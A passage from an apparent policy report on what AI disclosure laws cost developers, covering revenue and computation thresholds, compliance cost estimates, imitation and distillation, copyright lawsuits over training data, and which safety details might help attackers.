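The state laws on frontier models do the reverse by requiring the most disclosure from the largest developers. Small AI companies could therefore learn more from their big rivals' disclosures than they reveal in their own. California's AB 2013 is closer to the European rules because it has no size threshold. If a start-up built a shipping model on an unusual archive of port records and named its source, a much larger developer could buy the same records.

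### Avoiding the thresholds in AI laws

A developer near a threshold in an AI law could try to stay below it, like the companies near $75 million, but some thresholds would be easier to avoid than others.

| Threshold | How a developer might stay below it | What it would give up |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | Delay or turn down sales | Income and growth |
| Computation | Stop training slightly early | Perhaps a little of the model's ability |
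| Users of one model | Divide customers between similar models | Possibly very little |

A revenue threshold is probably the hardest to avoid for long. The median rise in audit fees that GAO found, $219,000, is only about 0.04% of $500 million, so a company would be foolish to give up much business to avoid it. AI audits could cost far more, but a fast-growing developer would still soon pass the threshold. It might delay a few contracts until January to gain a year, which legislators could prevent by averaging revenue over several years.

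A developer can control computation much more precisely. If the threshold is 10^26 operations, it can stop training at 9.5 × 10^25 and lose only 5% of the planned training. Outsiders can look up a company's share price, but they usually can't see how much computation a developer has used, so a regulator would need access to its records. Stopping training early does less harm than a company's decision not to build a factory, because a weaker model may also be less dangerous. The greater risk is that better training methods will let developers build dangerous models well below the threshold. H.R. 8094 allows for this by also covering models with risky abilities, however little computation they used.

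H.R. 8094's threshold of 10 million monthly users applies to each model separately. If Larch had 18 million users, it could stay below the threshold by offering two nearly identical models with 9 million users each. The FTC could prevent this by counting the users of closely related models together.

### Phasing in the duties

A single threshold encourages companies to stay below it because crossing it triggers all the costs at once. Suppose an AI law costs a company $1 million a year once its revenue reaches $500 million, and the company keeps 10% of its revenue as profit. It would need another $10 million in revenue to cover the cost. If the duties were instead phased in over four thresholds, each adding $250,000 a year, it would need only $2.5 million more in revenue at each one, so it would have much less reason to stay below it.

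Under Section 404, every listed company assesses its own controls, but only larger ones need an auditor's opinion on them. Emerging growth companies are exempt from that opinion for up to five years after listing if they stay below certain limits, including $1.235 billion in annual revenue.

The SEC's 2026 proposal would expand what began as a temporary exemption. Companies would need an auditor's opinion on their internal controls only if they had filed reports for at least five years and had a public float of $2 billion or more for two years running. The SEC estimates that 1,596 companies would become exempt, about 60% of those now covered. They would still have to assess their own controls and have their accounts audited, according to Cooley's *SEC Proposes Simplified Filer Status Rules and Expanded Disclosure Accommodations* (2026). Fewer companies would probably keep their float below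 $75 million to avoid the requirement, and the two-year test would make it harder to avoid through a brief fall in the share price.

But Georgiev (2026), a law professor who wrote to the SEC to oppose the plan, points out that the five-year wait would exempt some very large companies. GE Vernova, which separated from General Electric, has a public float of $144 billion and about 75,000 employees. It already gets the auditor's opinion, but would no longer need one because it has not filed reports under its own name for long enough. If an AI law gave new companies a similar grace period, a large technology company could restart the grace period by moving its AI laboratory into a new company. The grace period should therefore start when the business first crosses the threshold, regardless of who owns it at the time.

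A grace period also leaves the newest companies unchecked when they may be most likely to make mistakes, as the emerging growth companies' corrections suggest. Investors can pay less for shares to offset that risk, but people whom a start-up's model might harm have no such protection. Legislators could phase in audits and detailed public reports as an AI company's revenue grows, while requiring incident reports and basic safety tests from the start for any model with dangerous abilities.

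## What AI disclosure costs: compliance, imitation, lawsuits and security

GAO could measure the cost of an audit rule because listed companies report what they pay their auditors. Nobody has similar records for AI developers, so the debate over AI disclosure relies on estimates, which differ enormously. For a large developer, writing the documents probably costs less than imitation, lawsuits or security problems. Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay authors $1.5 billion in one copyright case, roughly a thousand times the highest compliance cost per model in the estimate below.

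### An estimate of 0.07% to 1.34%

The lowest well-known figures come from *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) by The Future Society, a nonprofit that favours stricter rules. The report estimated the cost of complying with a demanding draft by the European Parliament, which would have required general-purpose developers to evaluate their models with independent experts, write technical documentation and run a quality management system (a set of procedures for following the rules and recording compliance).

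| Item | How The Future Society estimated it | Model trained with 10^24 operations | Model trained with 10^26 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra internal evaluations | Five staff on San Francisco salaries, for three months (smaller model) or just over five (larger) | €362,500 | €644,000 |
| External evaluation | Experts at $3,000 a day, staff to help them, a €30,000 fee and an allowance for repeating failed evaluations | €101,000 | €410,000 |
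| Documentation and quality management | Based on official EU figures for other AI products | €360,000 | €360,000 |
| Total compliance cost | Sum of the above | €824,000 | €1.41 million |
| Investment in the model | Chips, other hardware, energy and a year's staff pay | €60.7 million | €1.99 billion |
| Compliance as a share of investment | Total cost divided by investment | 1.34% | 0.07% |

(The first column's figures actually give 1.36%. The Future Society seems to have rounded each item down before adding them.)

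The percentages depend on the investment figures. The Future Society counted the full purchase price of the chips against a single model, though a developer can reuse them for the next one. *SB 53 FAQs*, an explainer on California's bill, cites an estimate that a training run at the bill's computation threshold would have cost about $70 million in mid-2024. The €1.41 million would be about 2% of that amount, rather than 0.07%.

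For the smaller model, €41.4 million of the investment is staff pay, a figure based on half of OpenAI's 2022 wage bill. A developer with a tenth of those staff costs would have invested about €23 million, and compliance would cost 3.5% of that.

But most of the compliance cost has little to do with disclosure. Technical documentation accounts for at most €30,000 of the €360,000, and the rest pays for the quality management system. The developer would also have to run the evaluations even if it didn't publish the results.

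Since 2023, the EU has adopted different duties, including the public training data summary, for which The Future Society had no separate item. The Future Society knew of no model above 10^26 operations, whereas Epoch AI, a research group, projects tens to hundreds by 2030. Epoch AI also estimates that training costs rise 3.5-fold a year, while Poleg's *The price of the frontier* uses Epoch AI's data to show that the cost of the most expensive run has risen only about tenfold since GPT-4. Even on the lower figure, if compliance costs had doubled, their share of a leading model's cost would have fallen by four-fifths.

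Developers also release models more often, and they have to pay for evaluations of each one. Four releases a year at the 10^26 level would bring the evaluation bill to about €4.2 million, which is still small for a company that can afford to train such models.

### Where 17% and €400,000 come from

Critics of the EU AI Act often quote two much more alarming figures. Both go back to a study for the European Commission, but neither measures what disclosure costs a developer of general-purpose AI.

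*Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (Renda, Arroyo and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of an AI system that cost €170,000 to develop. If the law classed the system as high-risk, as it might class software that grades students, meeting five requirements would add €29,277, or 17%, to that cost. Keeping records and providing information would account for €8,017, or just under 5% of the development cost. The rest would go on training data, human oversight, and making the system accurate and robust.

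The 17% is also based on a developer that did none of this already. Renda and colleagues expected existing practice and experience to cut the cost by around 36% by 2025, which would lower the share to about 11%.

The other figure comes from Mueller's *AI Act Would Cost the EU Economy €31 Billion Over 5 Years*, a report from the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank. Mueller said a small business could pay up to €400,000 for one high-risk product, about 40% of the profits of a firm with a turnover of €10 million. *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021), a reply from CEPS, the institute that led the original study, suggests that Mueller added €330,000 to set up a quality management system to €71,400 to run it for a year. An EU official told Tech Monitor that the figure was a maximum for a company of 100 people starting from scratch, and came from an expert on medical devices.

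According to ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021), Mueller defended counting the quality system, and Commission staff replied that most companies making AI systems already had one. The Future Society's low estimate includes the same €330,000, which looks negligible there because the investment is so much larger.

*Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) and *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (Marino and Lane, 2026) still quote both figures without the assumptions behind them. The choice of method also greatly affects the estimate. Intellera (2022) used four scenarios to estimate the Act's cost for a small or medium-sized provider, and its results ranged from €229,444 to almost €4 million, or 1% to 17% of revenue.

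Later estimates for high-risk products are similar or higher. The industry group DIGITALEUROPE expects a company of about 50 people to pay €320,000 to €600,000 at first and then up to €150,000 a year, according to Digital Watch's *DIGITALEUROPE urges changes to EU AI Act rules for industry*. *How to Comply With the EU's AI Act* reports a 2024 estimate by Germany's statistics office of about $600,000, plus $100,000 a year. These figures are relevant to a company selling AI for medical devices, but are a poor guide to the cost of publishing a system card.

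### Do official estimates understate the burden?

*How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* (Rinehart, 2025) compares official estimates for three American rules with estimates from chatbots asked to act as compliance officers. Of the three, the Commerce Department's proposal is the closest to AI disclosure, because it would have required developers of advanced models to report to the government every quarter. The table gives the estimated hours per company in the first year.

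| Rule | Official estimate | ChatGPT | Claude and Grok |
|---|---|---|---|
| California privacy risk assessments | 120 | 90–250 | 400–580 |
| California rules on automated decisions | 240–360 | 80–300 | 450–730 |
| Commerce Department reporting | 333 | 280 | 1,140 (Claude), 380 (Grok) |

Rinehart concludes that official figures may be too low. The chatbots' estimates of continuing costs were all higher than those of California's economists, but ChatGPT's first-year estimates were often lower than the official ones. None of the chatbots had data on a company's actual spending, so their estimates are guesses, as the official ones are.

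Rinehart's other evidence is more persuasive. Three industry groups told the Commerce Department that it had badly underestimated the work. In 2018, GAO reviewed 200 official estimates of paperwork and found large errors in both directions, including one estimate that was as much as $270 million too low and another that was more than 12 million hours too high. These errors are a good reason to distrust official estimates, but not to assume the true cost is always higher.

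Even the chatbots' higher figures are small for a frontier developer. Rinehart also asked them about New York's RAISE Act, and AEI's *Why New York’s New AI Legislation Is Problematic* reports estimates of 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year. At about $100 an hour, the rate California's economists used for lawyers, that is $107,000 to $281,000. The law's main duties apply to companies with revenue above $500 million, so the cost would be less than 0.06% of revenue.

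Governments have not produced much better figures since. The UK government's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an assessment of possible copyright reforms, does not estimate the cost of transparency. It says developers could feasibly publish high-level summaries of training data, but would find detailed, auditable reports harder and might be unable to list every copyrighted work. The European Commission's *Simpler digital rules to help EU businesses grow* (2025) promised savings of up to €5 billion by 2029, but that figure covers many digital rules. The Jacques Delors Centre's *The EU's Digital Omnibus is heading in the wrong direction* (2026) criticizes the savings estimates as simplistic and one-sided.

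No frontier developer seems to have published what it spends on disclosure, but developers' behaviour provides some evidence. Meta withheld a Llama model from the EU in 2024, citing unpredictable regulation, but the UK government found no sign of leading developers withdrawing models because of the EU's transparency rules. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Bloomberg Government that transparency shouldn't be framed as an "additional burden".

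### Illustration: the same cost at two companies

Suppose a disclosure law requires 2,500 hours of staff time a year at $100 an hour, whatever the company's size. Both companies below have a 10% profit margin before this cost.

| | Large developer | Small developer |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $500 million | $5 million |
| Cost of compliance | $250,000 | $250,000 |
| Share of revenue | 0.05% | 5% |
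| Share of profit | 0.5% | 50% |

The small company might reasonably give up on the product. In practice its costs would be somewhat lower, because it has fewer models and datasets to describe. Renda and colleagues calculated that a company of 50 people would pay about 80% as much as one of 100 for a quality system and one product. But they assumed that about half of most set-up costs were fixed, so their estimate is not independent evidence that small firms pay more for their size. The accounting research provides that evidence for audits.

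Legislators can avoid most of this problem by covering only developers above a threshold. New York originally defined large developers by computation, but Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that it later adopted California's $500 million revenue threshold. New York also exempts universities, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026). A law without a threshold, such as California's AB 2013, can limit the work it requires. A summary that took 40 hours would cost the small company $4,000, or 0.08% of its revenue.

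### What a rival can learn from a method

A rival can try a released model, run public tests on it and read the developer's advertising. A document therefore helps the rival most when it covers what the rival couldn't learn in these ways, such as how the developer trained the model or which experiments failed.

DeepSeek's publication of R1 in January 2025 showed how useful a training method can be. Four months earlier, OpenAI had released o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, but had not explained the training in detail. *DeepSeek-R1* describes a fairly simple method. The model attempts a mathematics or coding problem several times, a program checks the answers, and the training rewards the attempts that do better than the others. The paper also describes two approaches that did not work, which could save other developers the expense of trying them.

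Within days of the paper's release, researchers at Berkeley reproduced the basic effect in a small model playing a number game, for about $30 of computing. Hugging Face started a project to recreate the training data and code, which DeepSeek had not released. Neither effort produced a copy of R1, but newcomers no longer had to discover the basic method themselves.

Customers also gained. DeepSeek initially charged $2.19 per million output tokens for R1, while OpenAI charged $60 for o1. The paper alone cannot explain the low price, because DeepSeek also released the weights, which let other companies run the model.

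The episode also shows that secrecy offers limited protection. OpenAI had kept its methods private, and DeepSeek still matched o1 on several tests within about four months. A rule requiring developers to publish their methods after a year might therefore do them little competitive harm, at least while rivals catch up this fast.

### Distillation needs outputs, not documents

OpenAI said soon after R1's release that it had evidence DeepSeek had trained on outputs from OpenAI's models. DeepSeek later said it had not done so deliberately, though web pages in its training data contained text that OpenAI's models had written. In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude.

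A rival can distil a model by sending it many questions and training another model on the answers. DeepSeek openly distilled its own model, R1, by training smaller models from Alibaba and Meta on about 800,000 examples produced largely with it. One of these did better than a model of the same size that DeepSeek had trained directly with its reinforcement learning method, so in that comparison having R1's outputs was more useful than knowing the method.

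Developers can make distillation harder by checking accounts and limiting unusual use, but withholding a safety framework or system card would not help. A rule that made developers show every user a model's full written reasoning would make distillation easier, though, because rivals could use the reasoning as training material. OpenAI hid o1's reasoning partly for this competitive reason.

### Would developers invest less?

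AI developers might cut back on experiments if they had to publish their methods, as gas companies did after they had to publish their fracking recipes. Training spending has kept rising since R1, but that is weak evidence against this worry because most leading American developers still keep their best methods secret.

The UK government thinks rules that exposed proprietary datasets or weights could lead some closed developers to delay releases in Britain or avoid the country. It expects this to depend on the cost of disclosure, whether other large markets have similar rules, and whether developers can protect sensitive information. A short list of data sources should deter developers less than a full account of how a model was trained. By the UK government's figures, the market for AI training datasets was worth only about 1% of global AI investment in 2024, so a rival that learned where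 to buy the same data would still have to pay for chips and researchers. An exclusive archive could be an exception.

Disclosure can help new companies learn from the leaders' methods, but it can also hurt them if they must pay the same fixed compliance costs as the leaders. A revenue threshold would spare them those costs. Publishing full training recipes would spread the most knowledge, but it would also do the most to weaken the leaders' reasons to invest.

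### How naming data leads to lawsuits

An author who sues an AI developer for copyright infringement must claim that the developer copied her work, which is hard if she does not know what data it used. The UK government cites a survey of artists in which 22% said developers had trained AI on their work and 63% were unsure. Knowing the name of a dataset a developer used can give artists enough information to start a case.

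Meta named Books3, a collection of pirated books, as part of the training data in its 2023 paper on the first Llama model. Authors including Richard Kadrey and Sarah Silverman used the paper in their lawsuit that July. Less than two weeks later, Meta released Llama 2 with a paper that described the training data only as a new mix of publicly available data. Meta may have chosen the vaguer description before the lawsuit, but a lawyer could still conclude from the case that developers are safer not naming their datasets. A judge ruled for Meta on the main claim in June 2025, so even a developer that wins can face nearly two years of litigation.

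Anthropic's case ended differently. In 2024, three authors sued the company, citing a 2021 research paper that described its use of the Pile, a public dataset that included Books3. During discovery, when each side must hand over relevant documents, they learned that Anthropic had also downloaded millions of books from two pirate libraries, Library Genesis and Pirate Library Mirror. The judge held that training on books was fair use, but that keeping a library of pirated copies was not. Anthropic then agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of roughly 480,000 books.

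The settlement covered books from the two pirate libraries, which Anthropic had not named in its paper. The source it did name helped the authors sue, and the court then compelled Anthropic to disclose the facts that cost it more. A developer that names one questionable dataset therefore risks having to reveal everything else.

Anthropic paid the $1.5 billion because of how it had obtained the books, and the money goes mostly to the people whose books it took and their lawyers, so it would be wrong to count the whole sum as a cost of disclosure. Society loses through the legal work, weak claims that companies settle to avoid a trial, and useful information that developers stop publishing. Better disclosure can reduce some of these losses. Parties to copyright cases told the UK government that they spend huge sums on discovery, and a reliable list of sources could make some of that unnecessary.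 The law firm Faegre Drinker (2026) notes that the limited disclosure British law requires makes copyright harder and more expensive to enforce.

A developer that has licensed its data has much less to fear, and can use the summary to reassure customers. The burden falls mainly on developers that have something to hide or whose practices no court has yet judged. Developers in the second group have a fair complaint, because they could face years of litigation over conduct that turns out to be legal.

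Safety test results create a different legal risk. If a company published evidence that its chatbot gave dangerous medical advice and then released it unchanged, an injured user could argue that the company knew of the danger. Keeping the evidence private might not prevent this, because a court could order the company to hand it over.

### Which details would help an attacker?

The security risk of a document depends more on its level of detail than on its subject. A developer can usually say that its model gives experts significant help with biology, how it compares with earlier models, and whether outside testers agreed. An attacker might learn from this which model to try, but not how to misuse it. Governments, customers and other developers can use the same information to prepare.

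Test material can be far more dangerous. Questions about weapons, the correct answers and experts' comments on a model's mistakes could together serve as instructions. This material stays hazardous for years, so delaying publication would not solve the problem. Developers should restrict it to the few testers who need it.

Details of safeguards are also sensitive, because an attacker could use a description of what triggers a filter or of a weakness that the developer has not fixed. Such a description loses most of its value to attackers once the developer fixes the weakness. Software researchers commonly give a company about 90 days to repair a flaw before they publish it. AI developers could adopt a similar delay, although a weakness in open weights may remain in copies that nobody updates.

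Too much secrecy also weakens security. If the same attack works on several companies' models, a developer that keeps it secret leaves the other companies exposed.

### Public, redacted or regulator-only?

Suppose Larch, the invented AI developer, finds a way around its biological safeguards that works in 12 of 400 attempts. If it publishes everything, outside researchers can check the result, but attackers can also use the method until a fix is ready.

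Larch could instead publish the 3% success rate and the number of attempts, and state that it had removed the method. The public would learn how serious the problem was, and the security risk would be small. Larch would spend more time preparing the document, because someone with both technical and legal knowledge would have to decide what to remove. It could also remove embarrassing facts and claim security as the reason, unless officials checked a sample of its redactions.

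If Larch told only a regulator, it could include the method without rivals learning anything. But customers could not use the information to choose a safer model, journalists could not ask why Larch had released this one, and the public would depend on the regulator to act. The regulator would also need to keep the information secure.

California combines the last two approaches for incidents. The reports are confidential, but the public will see yearly totals drawn from them, according to Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025). Because there are so few large developers, the totals may be too small to show a trend, and readers may still be able to guess which company was involved.

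Charnock and colleagues propose giving the public a summary and the regulator the details, which is usually the best arrangement. Disclosing only to the regulator makes most sense for training recipes, hazardous test material and weaknesses the developer has not yet fixed. It makes least sense for the names of public datasets, because copyright owners are the people who most need them.

### Rating the costs

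The table rates what each kind of mandatory public disclosure would cost a large developer. "E" marks a rating based mainly on evidence from AI or a comparable industry, though the cost may not have been measured precisely. "J" marks a judgement. The lawsuit ratings reflect the developer's exposure, not the loss to society.

| Disclosure | Compliance | Imitation | Lawsuits | Security |
|---|---|---|---|---|
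| Safety framework | Low (E) | Low (J) | Medium (J) | Low (J) |
| General summary of training data | Low (E) | Low (J) | Medium (J) | Low (J) |
| Names of datasets and websites | Medium (J) | Medium (J) | High (E) | Medium (J) |
| Training methods and exact data mix | Medium (J) | High (E) | Medium (J) | Medium (J) |
| Summary of existing test results | Low (E) | Low (J) | Medium (J) | Low (J) |
| New evaluations and their results | Medium (J) | Low (J) | Medium (J) | Low (J) |
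| Hazardous test material | Low (J) | Low (J) | Low (J) | High (J) |
| Details of current safeguards | Low (J) | Medium (J) | Low (J) | High (J) |
| Incident reports | Low (J) | Low (J) | High (J) | Medium (J) |
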